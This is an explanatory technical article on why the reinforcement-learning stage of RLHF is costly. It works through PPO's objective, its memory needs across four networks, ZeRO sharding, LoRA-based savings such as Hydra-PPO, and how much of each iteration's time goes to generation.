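# The computing cost of reinforcement learning in RLHF and the turn to offline preference methods

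## What does the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF do?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give the kind of answers that people prefer. A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining on large amounts of text makes the model good at continuing documents, which is a different skill from answering requests. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the untuned Llama 3.1 405B, which completed a sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with state governors, executive orders and calendar trivia. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. It is now part of post-training, a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program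 can check.

### From example answers to a reward model

The classic RLHF recipe comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT project. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes it in three stages.

The project began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Hired labellers wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the team trained the pretrained model GPT-3 to reproduce them token by token. Next, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model wrote answers to 31,000 further prompts. The reward model scored these answers in place of the labellers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise its scores. People preferred the answers of the finished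 model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, of a network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

A reward model is usually a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the one that lost, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score. Then

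$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the labeller's actual choice, averaged over the dataset $D$ of comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

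Only differences between scores matter here, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own example answers scored zero on average.

The reward model predicts human preferences only roughly. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and in a cross-validation test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside their training group about 70% of the time.

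### The objective, and why it needs sampling

The model under training in the last stage is the policy, or actor. It starts as a copy of the SFT model. A second copy, the reference model, stays frozen. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

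Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, and $D$ now supplies only prompts. The first term is the expected reward of the answers the policy generates. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

The KL term is needed because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. A policy that moves far enough from such text will find answers that score highly but that nobody likes. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) saw this happen even with the penalty in place when they reproduced an earlier OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts, as described in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. Two of their one-billion-parameter runs drifted to a KL divergence of roughly 50 and 85. Both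 reached a higher value of the objective, but GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and some of the output consisted of whole sentences without spaces.

Ordinary neural-network training differentiates the objective with respect to the weights and takes a step uphill. This works for SFT because the text is given and its probability changes smoothly with the weights. In the reinforcement-learning stage, the text is sampled from the model. A small change to a weight shifts the probabilities slightly, but each sampled token either stays the same or jumps to a different one. The reward model receives only the sampled tokens, so the reward cannot be differentiated back through the sampling step to the weights. The expectation over all possible answers does vary smoothly with the weights, so in principle one could avoid sampling by summing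 over every answer. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 48 tokens, however, that sum has about $10^{225}$ terms.

Policy-gradient methods, a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms, get round the problem with an identity from calculus:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big],$$

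where $R(y)$ is whatever reward the answer $y$ receives. The right-hand side needs no derivative of the reward. It is enough to sample some answers, score them, and make each one more or less probable in proportion to its score. The identity holds for answers drawn from the current policy, however, which is why the method calls for new text as the policy changes.

### Advantages, the critic and the PPO loss

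Raw reward scores make a poor training signal. On an easy prompt almost every answer may score well, and the method would then raise the probability of good and mediocre answers alike. Training therefore uses the advantage, which is an answer's reward minus the expected reward. Subtracting the expected reward leaves the average direction of the update unchanged and removes much of the noise.

In RLHF the algorithm computes an advantage for every token. Each token counts as one action, while the reward model's score arrives only once, at the end of the answer. The KL penalty is spread over the tokens, so that each one carries a deduction of $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability and the reference model's. To say how good the prospects were at a given token, the method needs a forecast from that point, and the critic, or value model, supplies it. For an unfinished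 answer the critic outputs the total reward still to come. In the simple form that *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) sets out, the advantage at token $t$ is

$$A_t = G_t - V(x, y_{<t}),$$

with $G_t$ the reward actually collected from token $t$ onwards and $V$ the critic's forecast. Many implementations use a smoothed version, generalised advantage estimation, which blends the observed reward with the critic's later forecasts.

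The critic usually begins as a copy of the reward model. Unlike the reward model, it has to keep training, because the expected reward depends on the policy, which keeps changing. Training minimises the squared error between the critic's forecast and the outcome. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the OpenAI experiment that Huang and colleagues later reproduced, the critic and the policy had entirely separate weights. The paper explains that with shared weights, early updates to the critic could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining.

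The algorithm that turns advantages into updates is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Plain policy-gradient methods use each sample for one update and then discard it. PPO takes several update steps on the same batch, which makes better use of the samples but brings a danger, since after the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote them. PPO therefore tracks, for each token, the ratio between its probability now and its probability when the policy generated it:

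$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

It then minimises the clipped loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2. For a token with a positive advantage, the loss rewards a higher probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, and beyond that there is nothing more to gain. For a negative advantage the limit is 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided: if an update has moved a token in the wrong direction, the full gradient remains to pull it back. Schulman and colleagues tested what clipping contributes on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with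 $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without any clipping or penalty the average was −0.39, worse than random.

### One iteration as six operations

PPO-based RLHF uses four networks: a policy, a reward model, a reference model and a critic. They can differ in size; InstructGPT used 6-billion-parameter reward models even for its 175-billion-parameter policy. But all four are normally language models, and together they strain the hardware's memory. *REAL* (Mei, Fu and colleagues, 2024) divides one training iteration into six operations on these networks.

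| Operation | Network | Computation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Policy | Prefill, then decoding | An answer to each prompt |
| Score | Reward model (frozen) | One forward pass | One number per answer |
| Compare | Reference model (frozen) | One forward pass | A probability for each token, for the KL penalty |
| Forecast | Critic | One forward pass | Expected reward at each token |
| Update policy | Policy | Forward pass, backward pass, weight change | New policy weights |
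| Update critic | Critic | Forward pass, backward pass, weight change | New critic weights |

A forward pass runs text through the network from input to output. A backward pass then works back from the loss through the layers to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. An optimiser uses the gradient to update the weights. Frozen networks don't need a backward pass because their weights aren't updated.

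When an answer already exists, one forward pass can process all its tokens together, as happens when the reward model scores it. The policy, however, must generate an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. It first processes the whole prompt in a single pass, called the prefill, which yields the first token of the answer. During decoding, each further pass takes in the latest token and produces the next, until the answer ends. The system stores the intermediate attention results for earlier tokens (their "keys" and "values") in a KV cache, so it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at every step. Even with the cache, generating a long answer is slow because it takes many passes, one after another.

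### One summary through the loop

In one post from Huang and colleagues' data, a 22-year-old who has spent five years with a girlfriend has developed feelings for a friend and wants to know how to stop thinking about that friend. The task is to write a short summary of the post. Before reinforcement learning, their one-billion-parameter SFT model wrote a single sentence about having feelings for a friend and didn't mention the girlfriend. A 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored this summary −3.42.

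Suppose the policy generates that sentence in the first iteration. It can generate at most 53 tokens, and the code cuts the text at the end marker. (An answer with no end marker gets a fixed score of −1, which trains the policy to finish its answers.) The reward model scores the sentence −3.42. The KL penalty is zero for every token because the policy and the reference model are still identical and assign the same probabilities. Later in training, their probabilities differ. If the policy then gives a token a probability of 0.30 and the reference model gives it 0.20, the deduction for that token is $0.05 \times \ln(1.5)$, or about 0.02, with Huang and colleagues' setting of $\beta = 0.05$.

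Suppose the critic forecast a final reward of −2.5 at the word "friend" (an invented figure). The outcome was −3.42, so the advantage, ignoring smoothing, is −3.42 + 2.5 = −0.92. The policy update therefore lowers the probability of writing "friend" at that point. If the probability was 0.30, the loss stops favouring further reductions once it falls to 0.24, where the ratio of new to old probability reaches 0.8. The critic update moves the forecast towards −3.42. Other tokens and prompts share the same weights, so the actual changes are a compromise across the batch.

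Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 prompts. They updated the policy in four passes over each batch, then discarded the summaries and generated new ones with the changed policy. They repeated this for about 1,950 iterations, or a million summaries. The trained policy's summary of the same post mentions the five years with the girlfriend, the feelings for another person and the writer's confusion. The reward model scored it 2.87 and the human-written summary in the dataset −1.66, so the policy had learned to beat the human reference on the only standard the loop applies.

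### Online and offline training

An online method, such as PPO, generates new answers with the policy during training. These answers are called rollouts. An offline method trains on a fixed dataset and generates no answers during training. SFT and reward-model training are both offline. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, is also offline because it trains the policy directly on a stored set of compared answers. A model may well have written those answers, but they were written before training began and do not change as the policy does.

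### Counting the arithmetic

Two rules of thumb make the arithmetic of these operations comparable. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count floating-point operations (FLOPs), meaning single additions or multiplications. For a model of $N$ parameters,

- a forward pass takes about $2N$ FLOPs per token;
- a training pass, forward and backward together, takes about $6N$ FLOPs per token.

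The factor of two arises because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. A backward pass adds about $4N$, twice as much as a forward pass, because it must compute gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs of every layer, as *CWM* (2025) explains in its derivation of the same rule. By these rules, a model with 7 billion parameters uses 14 billion FLOPs to process a token and 42 billion to train on it.

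Both rules leave out a part of the attention computation that grows with the length of the text. Kaplan and colleagues put this part at $2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ FLOPs per token in the forward pass, for a model with $n_{\text{layer}}$ layers, a context of $n_{\text{ctx}}$ tokens and internal vectors of length $d_{\text{model}}$. In a standard design, this is a fraction $n_{\text{ctx}}/(12\,d_{\text{model}})$ of $2N$. With $d_{\text{model}} = 4{,}096$, the fraction is about 2% at 1,024 tokens, which is small enough to ignore for Reddit summaries. It is 67% at 32,768 tokens, so the rules badly undercount the computation for answers of that length.

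## Why does PPO need so much memory?

PPO trains two large networks at once, the policy and the critic, and training a network takes several times as much memory as running it. The reference model and the reward model are run but not trained, so they take up less than half of the memory even though they are half of the networks.

### Sixteen bytes or two

Large models train on graphics processors (GPUs), which have a limited amount of their own fast memory. Training usually uses mixed precision, in which the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers (2 bytes each) and the optimiser uses 32-bit numbers (4 bytes each). The optimiser needs the extra precision because a 16-bit number carries only two or three significant digits, so a small update added to it can be lost to rounding. Adam, the most common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and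 one of its square. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) lists the bytes needed for a model in training. A frozen model needs only those in the first line of the list.

| Bytes per parameter | Trained | Frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 |
| 16-bit gradients | 2 | – |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | – |
| Average gradient (momentum) | 4 | – |
| Average squared gradient (variance) | 4 | – |
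| Total | 16 | 2 |
| For 7 billion parameters | 112 GB | 14 GB |

Rajbhandari and colleagues explained why a GPU with 32 GB of memory could not train GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 3 GB of weights. The weights, gradients and optimiser data alone take 24 GB, or 16 bytes per parameter. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) uses the same figure per parameter.

For PPO with four models of 7 billion parameters, the sum is

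$$\underbrace{112}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{112}_{\text{critic}} + \underbrace{14}_{\text{reference}} + \underbrace{14}_{\text{reward}} = 252 \text{ GB}.$$

PPO needs 252 GB, 2.25 times the 112 GB that SFT needs to train one model. The policy and the critic account for 224 GB of that, so the ratio would still be 2 without the two frozen models. The ratio is lower when the critic and reward model are smaller than the policy, as they were in InstructGPT.

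Counting the bytes per parameter differently changes the total memory more than the ratio of PPO to SFT. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 18 bytes per trained parameter, which gives 280 GB for PPO, or 2.22 times as much as SFT. By either count, even SFT needs more memory than one A100, an Nvidia GPU with up to 80 GB.

### Activations and the KV cache

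These totals cover only what is in memory before any text goes in. A backward pass also needs the activations, the intermediate results that each layer produced in the forward pass. Rajbhandari and colleagues estimate about $12\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ activations per token for a model built like GPT-2. With 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each, GPT-2's activations fill 60 GB, two and a half times as much as everything in the table. For a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers and internal vectors of length 4,096, the formula gives 1.6 million values, or 3.1 MB, per token.

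The standard way to reduce activation memory is gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few activations and recomputes the others during the backward pass. In the GPT-2 example, this reduces memory from 60 GB to about 8 GB. It requires roughly one extra forward pass, which adds $2N$ FLOPs to the $6N$ of a training pass, or 33%. Frozen models don't need checkpointing because they have no backward pass, so the system can overwrite each layer's results as soon as the next layer has read them.

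Generation has its own demand, the KV cache. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, put it at $2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,d_{\text{model}}$ values for each token of prompt and answer. In the same 7-billion-parameter model that is about 0.5 MB per token. A prompt and answer of 1,024 tokens together take 0.54 GB, and 64 of them in parallel take 34 GB. A single text of 32,768 tokens takes 17 GB. (The formula assumes that every attention head has its own keys and values; many newer models share them between heads and need less.)

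The cache and the activations need not occupy memory at the same time. The system can discard the cache after generating the answers, and activations accumulate only during the updates. If the software releases each when it is no longer needed, peak memory is the model data plus the larger of the two.

### Spreading the bytes over several GPUs

In ordinary data-parallel training, every GPU holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. A model of 7.5 billion parameters then takes 120 GB on each GPU, however many there are. Rajbhandari and colleagues designed ZeRO to remove this duplication in stages:

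- Stage 1 splits the optimiser's 12 bytes per parameter. Each GPU updates one slice of the weights and sends the result to the others. With 64 GPUs, the 120 GB fall to 31.4 GB on each.
- Stage 2 also splits the gradients, which leaves 16.6 GB.
- Stage 3 also splits the 16-bit weights, which leaves 1.9 GB. The GPUs now have to fetch each layer's weights from one another during the passes, and communication rises by half. The earlier stages need no more communication than ordinary data-parallel training.

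The figures below come from applying the same formulas to PPO with four 7-billion-parameter models on eight GPUs. They assume that every GPU holds a full copy of each frozen model until stage 3.

| Sharding | Bytes per trained parameter, per GPU | Bytes per frozen parameter, per GPU | SFT, GB per GPU | PPO, GB per GPU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2 | 112 | 252 | 2.25 |
| Stage 1 | 5.5 | 2 | 38.5 | 105 | 2.73 |
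| Stage 2 | 3.75 | 2 | 26.3 | 80.5 | 3.07 |
| Stage 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 14 | 31.5 | 2.25 |

Partial sharding therefore raises the ratio of PPO's memory use to SFT's, because it reduces the memory each GPU needs for the trained models but leaves the frozen ones at full size. Full sharding restores the original ratio and brings each GPU's share well under 80 GB, though the eight GPUs together still hold 252 GB.

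Offloading moves data to the computer's main memory, which is larger and cheaper than GPU memory but slow for the GPU to access. In the version that *Systems for Parallel and Distributed Large-Model Deep Learning Training* (2023) describes, main memory holds the 32-bit weights and Adam's averages, the CPU performs the update, and the GPU receives fresh 16-bit weights. In the four-model example, this would leave 84 of the 252 GB on the GPUs. Transfers could take up to half of all training time in earlier offloading systems, according to Rajbhandari and colleagues. Frozen models are easier to offload because each runs only one forward pass per iteration. Offloading the optimiser does not reduce the memory that activations need. *RAST* (2025) treats the optimiser's share of GPU memory as negligible after offloading, but still allows 12 to 25 GB per GPU for activations, with checkpointing switched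 on.

### Measured memory and the count

Two PPO runs in *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) allow a direct check on the memory needed to train a critic. Both trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on mathematics using eight A100s, one with a trained critic of the same size and the other with a frozen one. Neither run held a separate reward model, because a program checked the answers in the first and the frozen critic's own scores supplied the reward in the second. Neither held a reference model, because neither used a KL penalty. Freezing the critic saves 14 bytes per parameter, or 7.0 GB per GPU when split across eight GPUs. The memory that the software reserved fell by 9.4 GB per GPU, from 32.4 to 23.0 GB. Li and colleagues attribute the other 2.4 GB to the activations of the critic's backward pass.

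However, that agreement is less exact than it looks, because some of the 9.4 GB was probably reserved memory that held no data. Peak allocated memory, the part of the reservation that did hold data, fell only from 22.0 to 18.9 GB.

RLHF software can reserve far more GPU memory than its data occupies. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Alleviating Memory Consumption in RLHF for LLMs*, profiled PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter policy on four 24 GB GPUs. With sharding, offloading and checkpointing all on, the data never occupied more than 5.4 GB per GPU, yet the software reserved 11.8 GB. The cause was fragmentation. Generation, scoring and training request memory blocks of different sizes, and the software keeps freed blocks for reuse even when they are too small or too scattered for the next phase. Zhou and colleagues calculate that fragmentation raised the peak by 46%.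 It could even cancel the benefit of sharding, as stage 3 alone reserved 17.3 GB, compared with 15.6 GB for stage 1.

To fix this, they ran a standard command after every phase to return unused blocks to the GPU. In the fully optimised run, reserved memory fell from 11.8 to 5.9 GB. Across the configurations where the command helped, it reduced memory use by 25% on average and lengthened training by about 2%. Part of PPO's high memory use therefore came from how memory was managed, at least in the two open-source systems they tested.

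### The claim of "over 3x"

The best-known figure for PPO's memory use comes from *Efficient RLHF* (Santacroce, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which reports that PPO needs over three times the memory of SFT, putting it out of reach of most practitioners. For Llama 7B, the paper estimates that full PPO would take 220 GB on each GPU with a batch size of one.

The paper's appendix on the experimental setup helps explain why the ratio exceeds 2.25. All experiments ran on eight A100s with ZeRO stage 1. As the table above shows, that setup alone raises the ratio to 2.73 and puts PPO's model data at 105 GB per GPU, close to the paper's estimate of 111.8 GB. Activations would have to account for the rest of the difference. The paper's comparison of memory use has no row for SFT, so one cannot check how much they contribute.

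The 220 GB figure is also an estimate. Full PPO did not fit in the GPUs' memory, so Santacroce and colleagues ran it on OPT 1.3B, a smaller Meta model, and scaled the result up. The scaled figure includes 101.3 GB of activations, eight times what they measured for a memory-saving form of PPO on Llama 7B with the same batch size. The memory-saving method has no obvious feature that would explain such a large gap. The estimate is good evidence that full PPO did not fit on their machine, but it does not reliably show how many times more memory full PPO needs.

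### One base model in four roles

The cheaper form uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices beside them. Where a layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA substitutes

$$W + BA,$$

in which $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. With $d = 4{,}096$ and the rank of 128 that Santacroce and colleagues used, $W$ has 16.8 million weights and the two small matrices have 1.05 million, or 6%. The frozen weights cost 2 bytes each and the added ones 16, so the layer needs about 3 bytes per original weight instead of 16.

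Santacroce and colleagues reduced PPO's memory in three steps.

1. **LoRA-PPO** applies LoRA to the policy and the critic. All four base models are now frozen, at 14 GB each by the simple count, and the memory also holds two small sets of trained matrices.
2. **Dynamic LoRA** removes two of the four base models. LoRA never alters the weights that the policy has in common with the reference model, so if the software skips the added matrices, the policy computes exactly what the reference model would. The same switch recovers the reward model from the critic, which began as its copy. Santacroce and colleagues report a saving of about 20% with no loss of performance.
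3. **Hydra-PPO** merges the remaining two. This requires a change before PPO begins: a single network with two output layers, one for the next token and one for the reward, learns from both tasks together. Its loss is the usual SFT loss on the preferred answer plus 0.1 times the reward-model loss on the pair. PPO then needs one base model with two sets of LoRA matrices.

In a Hydra-PPO iteration, the software switches on the policy's matrices to generate an answer, then the critic's matrices to predict the reward at each token. It switches both off to obtain the reward score and the reference probabilities. Updating the policy or the critic changes only that model's matrices. The joint first stage needs preference pairs, whereas ordinary SFT needs only example answers.

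Santacroce and colleagues also tried Joined Hydra-PPO, in which the policy and the critic share one set of matrices. The results below are for Llama 7B on Stack Exchange questions, with texts of 800 tokens.

| Method | Base models | LoRA sets | Batch size | Model, GB | Activations, GB | Total, GB | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full PPO (estimate) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 111.8 | 101.3 | 220 | – |
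| LoRA-PPO | 4 | 2 | 1 | 53.2 | 12.5 | 68.0 | 18.75 |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 1 | 1 | 4 | 14.3 | 51.4 | 67.9 | 5.01 |
| Hydra-PPO | 1 | 2 | 4 | 15.9 | 52.8 | 71.1 | 6.47 |

The model column closely matches the byte count. LoRA-PPO holds about four frozen copies, Hydra-PPO holds one, and the second set of matrices adds 1.6 GB. The totals are nearly equal because Santacroce and colleagues used the freed memory for a larger batch.

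Hydra-PPO is faster than LoRA-PPO because it uses a larger batch. Time per sample fell by 65%, from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds, and nearly all of the reduction came from generating and scoring answers. Hydra-PPO does no less work per answer in this phase, but it has room in memory to process four answers together. That took 19.5 seconds, while LoRA-PPO needed 17.2 seconds for one answer. The updates took about the same time per sample in both, 1.5 to 1.6 seconds.

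### Did the cheaper versions train good models?

GPT-4 graded each model's answers from 0 to 9, and Santacroce and colleagues turned the grades into an expected win rate for each method against all the others. The figures are averages over four datasets for Llama 7B and two for OPT 1.3B.

| Method | Llama 7B | OPT 1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 48.6% | 49.1% |
| Joint first stage only (Hydra-SFT) | 48.5% | 43.5% |
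| LoRA-PPO | 50.7% | 56.6% |
| Joined Hydra-PPO | 46.5% | 47.5% |
| Hydra-PPO | 55.5% | 52.3% |

Hydra-PPO did best with Llama 7B, while LoRA-PPO did best with the smaller 1.3-billion-parameter model. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to learn both tasks in the joint stage, which is consistent with Hydra-SFT's weak score at that size. For Llama 7B, they suggest that joint training produced a better reward model, but their data only partly support this. On summarisation, the joint and separate reward models were equally accurate, at 69%, but Hydra-PPO still led LoRA-PPO by 6 points. On a set of assistant conversations, the joint reward model was 9 points more accurate, but Hydra-PPO's lead was only 2 points.

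Joined Hydra-PPO, in which the policy and the critic share a single set of matrices, did worse than plain SFT on average for both models, and its win rate on Stack Exchange was 40%. Training was unstable, and the team needed several attempts to find workable settings. They suspect that sharing the matrices amplified PPO's existing instability. OpenAI's summarisation team had kept the critic's weights separate from the policy's for a related reason. Comparing the two Hydra versions suggests that the policy and the critic can safely share frozen weights, but that problems arise when they share the weights that training changes.

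Santacroce and colleagues never trained Llama 7B with full PPO, so these results don't show whether using LoRA with PPO lowers quality. They did find that LoRA performed worse than full training in the SFT stage.

### What these savings leave untouched

Santacroce and colleagues measured similar activation memory per answer across methods, with 12.5 GB for LoRA-PPO and 13.2 GB for Hydra-PPO. The GPT-2 formula would predict 2.5 GB for a text of that length, so its estimate is better treated as a lower bound. LoRA removes gradients and optimiser data for the frozen weights, but the backward pass still has to go through every layer to reach the small matrices.

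Activation memory was manageable with 800-token texts, but it grows with text length, and answers have since become much longer, particularly in training for mathematical reasoning. *MetroRLHF* (Cui and Cheng, 2025) trained models with LoRA of rank 4 on texts of about 32,000 tokens, using one AMD GPU with 192 GB of memory. A model with 0.6 billion parameters, whose weights take 1.2 GB, reached a peak of 72.3 GiB (77.6 GB). A model with 8 billion parameters did not fit on the GPU.

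*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also gives a theoretical memory budget with a fixed part and a part that grows with context length. For a model of about 4 billion parameters trained with GRPO, a method without a critic, LoRA reduces the fixed part from 69.4 to 18.6 GiB. Every 1,024 tokens of context add 3 GiB, so the context takes as much memory as the reduced fixed part at around 6,300 tokens and about five times as much at 32,768.

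Cui and Cheng reduce memory use by reusing the KV cache, which holds the keys and values computed during generation. Training normally processes a whole text at once because later tokens depend on earlier ones. With the earlier tokens' keys and values already stored, the system can load them, run the forward and backward passes on only the last block of text, and discard that block's activations. It then does the same for the preceding block, using the gradients passed back from later blocks. With blocks of 8,000 tokens, the 0.6-billion-parameter model's peak memory fell from 72.3 GiB to 29.1 GiB, and training time rose by only 4%. Blocks of 1,000 tokens reduced the peak to 12.2 GiB but nearly doubled the time. The method also allowed the 8-billion-parameter model to fit in memory, using 37.2 GiB. The cached values match the policy only until its weights change, so the method is better suited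 to training that makes one update per batch than to PPO, which usually makes several.

*QLoRA*, a variant of LoRA, also reduces the memory needed for the frozen weights by storing the base model in 4-bit numbers. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter model then occupies about 18 GB. The count of four models omits an extra copy of the policy's weights, which, according to the same source, many systems keep in a separate program that generates text. Releasing that copy during updates, when it is idle, raised the longest context in one LoRA run on a 32-billion-parameter model from 3,600 to 6,100 tokens.

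LoRA saves less arithmetic than memory. It avoids computing most of the weight gradients, which make up half of the backward pass, so a training pass falls from $6N$ FLOPs per token to a little over $4N$. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds a similar reduction, 25 to 30% per step, for PPO on a small robot-control network. LoRA saves no arithmetic during decoding, because each new token still passes through all the frozen weights. Even with its larger batch, Hydra-PPO spent three quarters of its time generating and scoring answers.

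## Where do the computation and the time go?

Generation accounts for a small part of the arithmetic in a PPO iteration, but it can take most of the time. Generation is slow because a GPU has to read the whole model from memory at every decoding step, and because a few long answers can keep a batch running long after the others have finished.

### Counting the operations in one iteration

*REAL* divided a PPO iteration into six operations, and *RPEG* (2026) uses the same six. Many systems add a seventh, a separate forward pass in which the training program recomputes the probability each token had when it was generated. The clipped loss needs these "old" probabilities, and the program that generates text often computes slightly different values from the program that trains the model.

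The table applies Kaplan and colleagues' rules of thumb ($2N$ for a forward pass, $6N$ for a training pass) to four models of $N$ parameters each.

| Operation | FLOPs per token, one pass over the batch | FLOPs per token, four passes |
|---|---|---|
| Generate the answer | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Recompute old probabilities | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Run the reference model | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Run the reward model | $2N$ | $2N$ |
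| Run the critic | $2N$ | $2N$ |
| Update the policy | $6N$ | $24N$ |
| Update the critic | $6N$ | $24N$ |
| Total | $22N$ | $58N$ |
| Generation's share | 9% | 3% |

SFT takes $6N$ per token for each pass over its data. Compared with one SFT pass, PPO therefore takes 3.7 times as much arithmetic per token with one pass over each batch, and 9.7 times as much with four. Four SFT passes over the same text would take $24N$ per token, and PPO with four passes takes 2.4 times as much as that.

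Implementations differ in which passes they need. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) takes the old probabilities directly from the generation software and the forecasts from the forward pass of the critic's update. These two changes reduce the total from $22N$ to $18N$. Gradient checkpointing adds $2N$ to each update, which raises the total from $22N$ to $26N$. Generation accounts for between 8% and 11% of the total in all these versions. The critic's forecast and update together take $8N$, four times as much as generation.

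### Reading the weights for every token

*HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes generation as memory-bound and the two updates as computation-bound. A GPU has to fetch each weight from its memory before it can multiply by it. When it processes a finished text, it fetches each weight once and applies it to all the tokens. During decoding, it processes only one new token per answer at a time and has to fetch every weight again for the next one.

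A model with 7 billion parameters has 14 GB of 16-bit weights, and an A100 reads about 2 TB per second. Each decoding step then takes at least

$$\frac{14 \text{ GB}}{2{,}000 \text{ GB/s}} = 7 \text{ ms},$$

and an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 7 seconds. The arithmetic for one token is 14 billion operations. At the A100's rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second, that takes 0.045 ms, so the arithmetic units have nothing to do for more than 99% of the time.

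A training pass over the same 1,000 tokens needs three times as much arithmetic, or 42 trillion operations. At half the GPU's rated peak speed, which is fairly good in practice, the pass takes 0.27 seconds of GPU time. Generating the answer takes 26 times as long as training on it.

Generating many answers at once changes this balance, because the GPU reads the weights once per step for all of them. With 64 answers in parallel, reading the weights still takes 7 ms per step, but the GPU must also read every answer's KV cache. For 64 answers of 1,000 tokens, the caches grow to 34 GB and average 17 GB. An average step therefore reads 31 GB and takes 15.4 ms.

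The table gives times in GPU-seconds for one pass over the batch, excluding the prompt. All times except those for generation are calculated at half the peak rate.

| | One answer | 64 answers together |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| Reading weights during generation | 7.0 s | 7.0 s |
| Reading KV caches during generation | 0.1 s | 8.4 s |
| Generation, total | 7.1 s | 15.4 s |
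| All other operations ($20N$ per token) | 0.9 s | 57.4 s |
| of which the policy update ($6N$) | 0.3 s | 17.2 s |
| Generation's share of the time | 89% | 21% |

Generation time roughly doubles while the output grows 64-fold. The other operations already used the arithmetic units well, so their time grows in proportion to the number of tokens. A training pass over the batch now takes slightly longer than generating it.

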